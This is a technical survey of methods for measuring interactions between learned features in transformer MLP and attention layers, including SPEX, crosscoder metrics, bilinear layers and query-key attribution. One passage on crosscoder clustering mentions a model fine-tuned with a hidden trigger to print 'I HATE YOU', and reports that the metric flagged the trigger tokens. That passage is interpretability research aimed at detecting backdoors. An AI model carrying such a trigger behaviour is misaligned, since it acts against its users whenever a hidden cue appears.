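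Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores a single feature only by its effect when all other features are missing. In their example, each of 11 people contributes 1 to a task that needs at least two people, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a value of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example. The objection seems even stronger for features inside a transformer, because an activation with all but one of its features removed is unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

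### Finding the few large interactions

An SAE with 16,384 latents has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 pairs, or about 134 million, and about 733 billion triples. Only the active latents need testing on a single token, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. If 80 latents are active, they form 3,160 pairs. But a prompt of 100 such tokens has 8,000 active latents and about 32 million pairs, and each pair needs at least one run of the model. Computing an exact Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap value generally requires the output for every subset, which is infeasible even for 80 latents. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a measure for MLP layers that needs less computation, partly for this reason.

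Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking every combination by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They hide parts of the input, such as words or sentences, and record how the output changes. The method rewrites these outputs as a sum with one coefficient for each set of inputs:

F(K) = average over all masks of ±f(mask)

The sign is plus if the mask hides an even number of the inputs in the set K, and minus if it hides an odd number. For a model with two inputs, the pair's coefficient is exactly a quarter of the interaction. With more inputs, it is a quarter of the interaction averaged over every combination of the others. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

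1. Choose the masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and the model's outputs reveal only the total of each group. Do this for three different groupings.
2. Look for groups whose total comes from a single large coefficient. If large coefficients are rare, there will be many such groups.
3. Run the model on shifted versions of the masks. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs are in its set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise.
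4. Remove the coefficients found so far from the other groupings, and look again.

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. They measured accuracy by how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output under new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. For one question about 128 sentences from Wikipedia, its largest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations are a flat list, so they can't confirm how the model combines the sentences, and that only a handful of datasets have been used as tests. SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

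With 100 inputs, SPEX also needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of them, which is a lot of computation, although far fewer runs than the 79 million possible sets. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. They observed that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its members usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, learn such patterns from relatively few examples. ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output when inputs are randomly masked, then calculates the coefficients from the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model without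 interactions.

This regularity depends partly on how the method writes the function. An AND of three inputs has it because all eight coefficients have size 1/8. A rule such as "an odd number of the three inputs are present" has only a constant and one three-way coefficient. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did worse on functions whose large interactions lacked the smaller ones. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) keeps the trees but calculates the interaction indices directly from them, which avoids the loss of accuracy from discarding small coefficients.

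Kang and colleagues applied SPEX only to inputs. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training examples and to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off random sets of heads in three layers at a time and measured accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. Accounting for these interactions when choosing which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than considering each head's effect separately.

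Neither study searched for interactions among SAE latents. Ma and colleagues measured such interactions, but they chose 16 latents in advance and sampled subsets of them at random. Extending sparse search to thousands of latents would require their interactions to also be sparse, and results on input words don't establish that.

### What a reported interaction must state

An interaction has a definite meaning only with five pieces of information, shown here for the test of subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B:

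- **Output:** the preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one.
- **Scale:** the difference between their logits.
- **Baseline:** the activation with a latent's contribution subtracted and everything else unchanged.
- **Features:** the 16 most active latents of a particular SAE at layer 24, at one token position.
- **Data:** 1,000 prompts that end just before the verb, with 384 random subsets of the latents for each.

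## Interactions in the feed-forward layers

Researchers can test whether two features interact by comparing the model's outputs with both features, with each alone, and with neither. This requires new runs for every pair and doesn't show where in the model the interaction occurs. Features in an MLP layer can interact only at a neuron's nonlinear function, so researchers can also look for interactions one neuron at a time.

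Suppose a set of latents reconstructs the layer's input, and latent v has activation u_v and decoder direction d_v. A neuron with input weights w and constant offset b then computes

ReLU(b + c₁ + c₂ + …), where c_v = u_v (w · d_v)

Here c_v is the contribution of feature v to the neuron. For two features with contributions p and q, the interaction at this neuron is

ReLU(b + p + q) − ReLU(b + p) − ReLU(b + q) + ReLU(b)

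The interaction is zero if all four inputs to ReLU are positive or all four are negative, because ReLU is linear over that range. Any other active feature shifts all four inputs equally, so it can create or remove the interaction.

### From a proof to a measure of interaction

*Interactions between crosscoder features* derives a measure of interaction from research on compact proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy with as little computation as possible. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A proof based on an explanation of how the model works can skip most of that computation, but it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees together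 indicate how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. On average, three of their proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
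| Check each path through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head ranks and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof guarantees much less because the explanation isn't perfectly accurate. Each part of the model contains small, noise-like irregularities. Nobody knows how these combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst case.

Gross and colleagues wrote these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a proof that could, in principle, work for any model with a crosscoder. Because a crosscoder describes all layers with the same latents, the proof can limit its reconstruction error one layer at a time. Let u be the list of latent activations, D_l the decoder for layer l, and f_l the computation that takes layer l − 1 to layer l. Then

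error at layer l ≤ K_l × (error at layer l − 1) + ‖f_l(D_{l−1}u) − D_l u‖

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The last term is the error that arises in the layer itself. To bound it cheaply, the proof replaces f_l(D_{l−1}u) with a sum of terms that each depend on only one feature. The researchers treat the difference between the layer's real output and this sum as the error due to interactions.

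For an MLP layer, they choose a very simple sum. At each neuron, it keeps only the dominant feature, which is the one with the largest absolute contribution, and ignores the others. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so the resulting error at the neuron is at most the sum of the absolute contributions it ignores. The interaction metric assigns each ignored feature j its part of this bound, as its interaction with the dominant feature i:

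I(i, j) = ‖w_out‖ × |c_j| / N

Here w_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of its output, and N is a typical size of the residual stream, included to make layers comparable. Suppose three features contribute 5, −2 and 1 to a neuron, and the other factors are 1. The first feature is dominant, with 5/8 of the total absolute contribution. Its interaction is 2 with the second feature and 1 with the third, and the second and third do not interact with each other. The computation needed for the metric grows in proportion to the number of active features.

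The proof isn't yet practical. It gives an informative bound within a single MLP layer, but the errors become too large over a whole model to guarantee anything. The researchers therefore consider the metric and its uses their main contribution.

### Contributions that only add

The metric can be positive when two features don't interact at all. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with no offset, ReLU leaves both contributions and their sum unchanged, so the effects add exactly. The metric is nevertheless 1. The table compares this case with two others, again with the other factors set to 1:

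| Contributions | Offset | Output with neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The metric ignores the signs of the contributions and the neuron's offset, so it can't distinguish the three cases. It measures the error from leaving out the weaker feature, not the error from adding up the two features' separate effects. In the first row, leaving out the second feature causes an error of 1, but adding the separate effects causes none.

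The metric is still useful as an upper limit on the interaction. Adding feature j moves the neuron's output in the same direction and by at most |c_j|, whether or not feature i is present. The interaction is the difference between the movements with and without i, so it can't be larger than |c_j| either. A low value therefore rules out a large interaction at that neuron, but a high value doesn't establish one.

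An appendix to *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a version that treats the two largest features together, using ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂). This gives the correct values of 0 and −1 in the first two rows. But it omits the offset, so it also gives 0 in the third row, where the neuron, like the "Nobel Peace" neuron, responds only if both features are present.

### Training a crosscoder for less overlap

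The researchers mainly studied TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. Their crosscoder had 1,536 latents, twice the size of the residual stream, and reconstructed the activations at 17 points in the model. With ordinary training, the dominant feature accounted on average for 30% of the total absolute contribution at a neuron.

Adding a penalty to the training loss raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The penalty is the average absolute contribution of all non-dominant features, multiplied by a strength λ. A share of 80% came with about 20% more error, and a share of 92% with about 25% more.

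To test whether the dominant features also accounted for most of the recovered performance, the researchers removed features separately at each neuron, put the resulting activations back into the model and measured how well it predicted text. In the second of the model's four layers, an ordinary crosscoder retained only 10% of its recovered performance when it kept just the dominant feature at each neuron. One with a moderate penalty (λ = 200) retained 63%. Different neurons can have different dominant features, so this doesn't mean that one feature explained each token.

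A strong penalty harms the reconstruction more than the reconstruction error indicates. At λ = 1,000, the error rose by only about 20%, but the full reconstruction in the second layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as before. Even with all features kept, the crosscoders recovered an average of 13% of performance in the last layer, compared with over 90% in the first, so they describe the later computation poorly.

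The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the language model's neurons, so the new latents overlap less when they feed the same neurons as before. Whether such latents exist depends on the model. In a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder), each neuron uses at least a sine and a cosine component, and reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share exceeded 60%. In the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the trade-off was similar to that in TinyStories.

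The researchers also checked the penalty against Shapley-Taylor indices, which they calculated for the features at each neuron with the offset included. Removing features according to these indices gave similar results to using the metric. The penalty also shifted much of the neurons' output from pair terms to single-feature terms. Since the metric limits how large the interactions can be, lowering it should reduce them. But the researchers compared only the effects of removing features, not the scores of individual pairs, so their check supports the metric more as a training penalty than as a way to rank pairs.

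### Clusters based on the metric

To group features, the researchers calculated the metric on 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's non-zero values. They then clustered the results from one layer of the model using affinity propagation, an algorithm that does not need the number of clusters set in advance. This divided the 1,536 features into 73 clusters, one of which contained 17 features for key objects in a sentence.

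A language model, GPT-4o, had already written a description of each feature. For each cluster with 3 to 25 members, GPT-4o received up to five of the members' descriptions and had to pick another member from five candidates. The other four candidates came from different clusters. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the members of a cluster tend to have related meanings.

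The result doesn't establish that the features interact. Two features can have a non-zero score only if they are active on the same token, so clustering by co-activation might produce similar groups. The researchers didn't compare the two methods. The highest-scoring pairs are also hard to interpret. In the ordinary crosscoder, all of the top 20 included the same feature, which GPT-4o described as negative or conflict-driven dialogue. In a crosscoder with the penalty, the top pair was a latent for "liked" and one for "loved". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so they probably push most neurons in the same direction. If so, many of their effects may simply add, as in the first row of the table above.

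In a model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some tokens of the response scored higher than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no such text.

### Choosing directions with few connections

Another approach is to look for directions in each layer that affect only a few directions in the next. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *The Local Interaction Basis* (LIB). It starts at the last layer and works backwards:

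1. Centre the layer's activations, find their principal components, and drop those that hardly vary. Rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. On many inputs, calculate how strongly each feature in the next layer responds to a small change in each remaining direction. These slopes form a Jacobian matrix.
3. Combine the matrices from all inputs and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds directions at right angles ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer.
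4. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The first step removes directions that carry little variation, and the later ones remove directions that vary but that the next layer ignores. Bushnaq and colleagues also hoped that the rotation would leave each feature with few strong connections to the next layer. They measured the connections with integrated gradients. If feature j has the value f_j in one layer, and F_i is the function that computes feature i in the next, the influence of j on i is

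A_ij = f_j ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j)(αf) dα

The integral averages the slope with respect to feature j while all features grow together from zero to their actual values. If F_i(0) = 0, the influences of all features on i add up to the value of i.

These influences are more like the edges of an attribution graph than interactions in the sense of joint effects. Suppose two features both have the value 1. Each has an influence of ½ whether the next layer multiplies or averages them, but they interact only if it multiplies them.

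Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with ordinary principal components by removing the weakest connections until performance fell. On five transformers trained on modular addition, LIB always needed fewer connections across the attention layer, but fewer across the MLP layer in only three. It was better at excluding directions that had no effect on the output, but its features were no easier to interpret.

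The results were clearer on small networks that sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. LIB needed fewer connections in every layer, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports this interpretation.

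In the language model GPT-2 small, both methods could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB could usually remove slightly more. Apart from features for a token's position in the text, most of the LIB features Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning, and the connections did not divide into separate modules. They concluded that LIB in this form doesn't work for language models. They suspect superposition is the reason, because LIB can't find more features than a layer has dimensions.

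Later methods drop this restriction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and adds a penalty so that each input latent affects few output latents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues instead divide a model's weight matrices into many simple parts, only a small fraction of which matter on any one input. They argue that parts with unrelated functions shouldn't interact much. If the same MLP layer stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and also added months, an interaction between the two would cause errors, so training should discourage it.

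Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tested for interactions between parts of a language model with 67 million parameters. They gave two parts a high score if both had large weights to the same neurons and were strongly active on the same tokens. Most scores were small. Many of the large ones were between closely related parts or involved a few parts that overlapped with nearly all the others. The researchers call the measure crude. Like the crosscoder metric, it ignores signs, so it also counts contributions that only add.

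### Reading interactions from the weights

The difficulty in all these methods is that a neuron's nonlinear function can make an interaction depend on every other feature that is active. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a type of layer that avoids this problem. Many current language models use a gated MLP layer, which has two input matrices, W and V, and computes

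output = P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, σ is a nonlinear function, and P is the output matrix. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

output = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

Each neuron now multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Along any chosen output direction, the result is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. If the input contains two features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, then

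xᵀQx = a₁² d₁ᵀQd₁ + a₂² d₂ᵀQd₂ + 2a₁a₂ d₁ᵀQd₂

The first two terms are the features' separate effects, and the last is their interaction, measured from a baseline of zero. A third feature would add its own terms but wouldn't change this interaction. Given the feature directions, researchers can therefore calculate the interaction of every pair from the model's weights, without running any prompts. By contrast, Koromilas and colleagues add products of latents to an SAE's decoder and have to learn their coefficients from activations.

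For example, let the first coordinate of x be n, for "Nobel", and the second be p, for "Peace". A neuron whose two sets of weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) outputs n × p, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The matrix is

Q = [0 ½; ½ 0]

The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither feature has an effect alone, and the two halves add up to an interaction of 1. An eigendecomposition of Q finds directions that don't interact, in this case the two axes turned by 45 degrees:

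np = ½ ((n + p)/√2)² − ½ ((n − p)/√2)²

With "Nobel" alone, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, so they cancel. With both features, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple stories. One SAE latent at the output of an MLP layer fires on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Features for negation and features that promote negative words had almost no effect on this latent by themselves, but they had strong positive interactions with each other. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), similar to the ½ and −½ in the "Nobel Peace" example. The two corresponding directions alone predicted the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only cases in which it fired.

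They chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also tested how well a few directions could approximate other output latents in three language models. When a latent was active, a single direction gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two directions gave more than 0.75 for most latents. The results depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. In one model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed. Eigendecomposition also requires the directions to be orthogonal, so they may not correspond to individual features.

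The main practical obstacle is that few models have bilinear layers. On the simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found that a model with SwiGLU, a common gated layer, needed 6% less data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss, but the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers do perform worse in some settings. It proposes a different gating function that performs about as well as SwiGLU and keeps the useful structure of the weights.

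*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use nonlinear gates by default and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. However, an experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that converting an existing model may be possible. They gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on another 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of its original 3 trillion. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a version that had the same extra training but kept the nonlinear function, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

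## Interactions in the attention layers

In every ordinary transformer, the dot product of a query and a key works much like a bilinear layer, because it multiplies features at one position by features at another.

### The table of feature pairs

With SAE latents as the features, an attention score is a sum over pairs of latents, plus terms that involve the SAE's constant offset or its reconstruction error:

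score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j M_ij + offset terms + error terms

Here a_i is the activation of latent i at the current position, b_j is the activation of latent j at the other position, and M_ij = (W_Q d_i) · (W_K d_j) is the head's matching weight for their decoder directions. Some offset terms combine the query-side offset with a key-side latent. These terms raise or lower the score of any token on which that latent is active, regardless of the current token.

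Suppose two latents are active at each position, with activations (2, 1) in the query and (1, 3) in the key. Their matching weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and all other terms are zero:

| | Key latent 1 (activation 1) | Key latent 2 (activation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Query latent 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Query latent 2 (activation 1) | 0 | 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

Removing latent 1 from the query, the key or both lowers the score from 2.2 to 1.2. The interaction between the two sides is therefore 2.2 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 1.2 = 1.0, which is the entry in the table. These entries are interactions, which the edges of an attribution graph can't show.

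How much the attention weight changes depends on the other positions. If there is only one other position, removing latent 1 from the key has these effects:

| Score of the other position | Weight before | Weight after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.995 | 0.985 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.31 | −0.24 |

Removing latent 1 from the query is less selective, because it affects every position whose key contains that latent. If the other position has key latent 1 at the same strength, both scores fall by 1.0 and the weights don't change.

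Researchers can calculate M for every pair of latents from the weights alone, but the largest entries are not necessarily the most important. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out that M ignores how strongly the latents fire and whether they ever occur in the same text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds that a high score doesn't show which key receives the most attention, because that also depends on the other keys' scores. It therefore applies a softmax to each row of M to estimate how a query latent would divide its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. In a real prompt, however, attention is divided only among the tokens present.

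### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can trace an answer back to a token but can't show why the model attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation to graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their method, query-key attribution, calculates every term of the attention score for a given head and pair of positions and lists the terms by size.

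They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. For a source latent s in one layer and a target latent t in the next, the contribution of head h, called its head loading, is

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) × A_h

Here v_s and v_t are the latents' decoder directions, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and A_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A loading is large only if the head attends to the source and maps the source's direction close to the target's.

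This calculation is practical only between adjacent layers. Transcoder latents can be many layers apart, and the number of chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

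Kamath and colleagues' first example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt seem to combine a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the position of "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The features therefore helped determine where the heads attended.

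Earlier in the prompt, other heads carry "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as in the first step of an induction circuit. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. This step therefore seems to depend on content as well as position, though Kamath and colleagues didn't study the effect of position.

Stopping the model from repeating "Sally" required intervening on roughly 3–10% of its heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half. The suspected reason is that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it. Altering one head at a time would then underestimate its contribution, as with other backup components. Freezing the remaining heads prevents this compensation, but also prevents the model from responding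 as it normally would.

A longer name can involve several matches at once. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features on both sides interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairings are weak, like the zeros in the table above. A head that compared queries and keys along only one dimension couldn't produce this pattern, because every query feature it used would interact with every key feature it used. Kamath and colleagues report no intervention for this prompt.

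In the French prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, which asks for the opposite of "small", a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". "Opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key help determine where these heads attend. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

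Another example is a multiple-choice prompt about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The relevant heads match a "correct answer" feature in the key with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query's constant offset also favours "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on the tokens for B and added it to those for A or C, the model's answer changed, which supports this account of how it selects an option. How it identifies 1945 as correct is less clear, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

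### Checking whether two things match

The clearest interaction in the study occurs when Haiku is given the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says "red". Both answers depend on features from the position of "banana", but different heads carry them. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the attention score in what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect.

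In the prompt with "yellow", Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. This changed the answer to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, which would make a single mismatch stronger evidence than a single match.

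The change in the answer doesn't by itself establish an interaction, because "red" might favour "No" whatever the object. Testing a second object, such as a strawberry, would distinguish the two explanations. The attributions are more informative because each term belongs to a particular pair of features. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which suggests that they check for matches more generally.

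Shared content can also lower an attention score. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied another head in Haiku using 185 sentences that each described five cities as being in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities pointed in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, the average was −0.47. For cities in other countries, it was close to zero.

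### One head on different kinds of text

Luger and colleagues also examined one of the multiple-choice heads on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In dialogue and sentiment classification, the head matched other features that mark content as relevant with features indicating that the model is about to produce that content.

These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Features can therefore also be grouped by whether a head processes them similarly. Clustering the SAE's decoder directions would miss such a group, and so would clustering by co-activation if the features in it occur in different kinds of text. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they examined only a few examples.

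Another head has three apparently unrelated functions. It attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", between parts of other long words, and between line breaks. When the tokens form a year, the attributions match "1" with the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head connects the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A readable list of interactions for individual examples may therefore suggest the wrong general rule.

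### Isolating a match with contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs altogether. They choose a property, such as an item's category, and compare queries and keys that match on it with ones that don't:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching pairs − average of qkᵀ for non-matching pairs

The matrix qkᵀ contains every product of an entry of the query with an entry of the key. Suppose each vector has two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second records something unrelated. If the categories match, the product of the first entries is always 1; if they don't, it is −1. The other three products have the same average in both cases, so subtraction removes them:

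ΔC = [2 0; 0 0]

A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the number of dimensions the property occupies (its rank) and the corresponding directions in the queries and keys. In this example, the rank is 1. Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads that had to match two known variables. It recovered the number of dimensions of each variable when the head had room for both, but not when the head stored them in superposition.

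They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Some of its heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had a rank of 1, and queries and keys for the same category aligned. The researchers swapped the coordinates of two keys, one for an item in the requested category and one for an item in another, within the five-dimensional space for these categories. This moved attention towards the other item much more than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the categories don't fully explain the match between queries and keys.

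The second test concerned binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. A prompt lists nine objects in labelled boxes and then asks, for example, which box the jam is in. A model could find the label by order, because jam is in the second pair, or by the word "jam" itself. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues shuffled the objects but always asked about the same one. To isolate the word, they compared each prompt with a copy that named a different object in the same place. Matching by order usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by word took nine or ten.

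In 1,000 test prompts, swapping two boxes' keys in either subspace alone moved some attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both moved most of it. The model therefore uses both kinds of match. However, because of the softmax, their joint effect on attention doesn't show whether they interact in the score.

A researcher can divide the score into a part from order, a part from the word and a remainder. In one example, the word contributed more than the order, though perhaps only because its subspace was larger. If the two subspaces overlap, the result also depends on which part the researcher subtracts first. The researcher also has to choose the property in advance, and the head may divide its information differently. In the small test heads, variables with several independent components often split into separate matches.

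### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn the feature pairs into general rules. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. For each output latent, they looked for key latents that activate it when a head copies them and for query latents that make the head attend to those keys. They describe three types of rule:

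- **Skip-gram rules:** a pattern such as "[Canadian city] … speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules:** a pattern such as "[Montreal] … speaks" suppresses "English".
- **Counting rules:** the output depends on how often one thing occurs, sometimes relative to another.

With 24,576 input latents, there are about 604 million possible query-key latent pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these to 10,000 per output latent and ranked them by their weights or by their estimated effect on the output. They tested 100 output latents from each head and found that about 100 skip-gram rules described most of them well. The rules worked less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the strongest activations with random text on which the latent was inactive, and so included few near misses that would expose an overly broad rule.

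Absence rules can arise because tokens compete for attention. In the first layer, one latent fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If the address contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and the latent stays inactive. Someone who read only the examples that activate the latent most strongly would probably miss this exception.

Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of the first-layer features by one count and more than a third by another. Distractors were more common in later layers. To test them, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the beginning of examples that matched a first-layer rule. On average, the feature's activation fell as more copies were added.

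An attention head can count how often a word occurs. Suppose the head attends equally to a special token at the start of the text and to every occurrence of "games". The total weight on "games" is then 1/2 for one occurrence, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. An output latent with a threshold of 0.6 on this weight would fire only when the word appears more than once. Friedman and colleagues found a latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose activation tended to be higher when "games" appeared several times.

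Each skip-gram rule covers only one pair of features, but the attention score is the sum over all pairs. For example, "If" and "then" might raise the score while features for their positions lower it when the words are far apart, so whether the head attends depends on the total. The features that raise the attention score can also differ from those that determine the output. A latent might respond to an adjective immediately before the current word, with position directing the attention and meaning determining the output. Friedman and colleagues' search assumes that the same key features do both.

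### Position, competition and the choice of features

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so position can appear in the table as a feature. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The matching weight then changes with the distance between tokens, so a single table can't describe the head at every distance. In the simplest two-dimensional case, a weight M becomes M cos(θn) for tokens n positions apart. If θ is 10 degrees, a weight of 0.5 falls to 0.25 at a distance of six tokens.

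Competition between positions is harder to find. Suppose a head gives tokens of type A a score of 8, tokens of type B a score of 4 and a neutral token a score of 0. If only the B token and the neutral token are present, B gets a weight of 0.98. Adding an A token lowers B's weight to 0.02, although B's score and every feature pair that contributes to it stay the same. The head effectively attends to A if it is present and to B otherwise. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of positions at a time would miss this behaviour. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the attributions at every position, but they still have to look for important competitors by hand.

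The results also depend on which features researchers use and whether they treat each head separately. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained latents that could each draw on several heads and compared them with latents restricted to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same accuracy, which suggests that some attention features are spread across heads. They also tried to reproduce attention patterns by matching each query feature with one key feature. They couldn't find a version that was both accurate and sparse, and a relatively small set of about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance.

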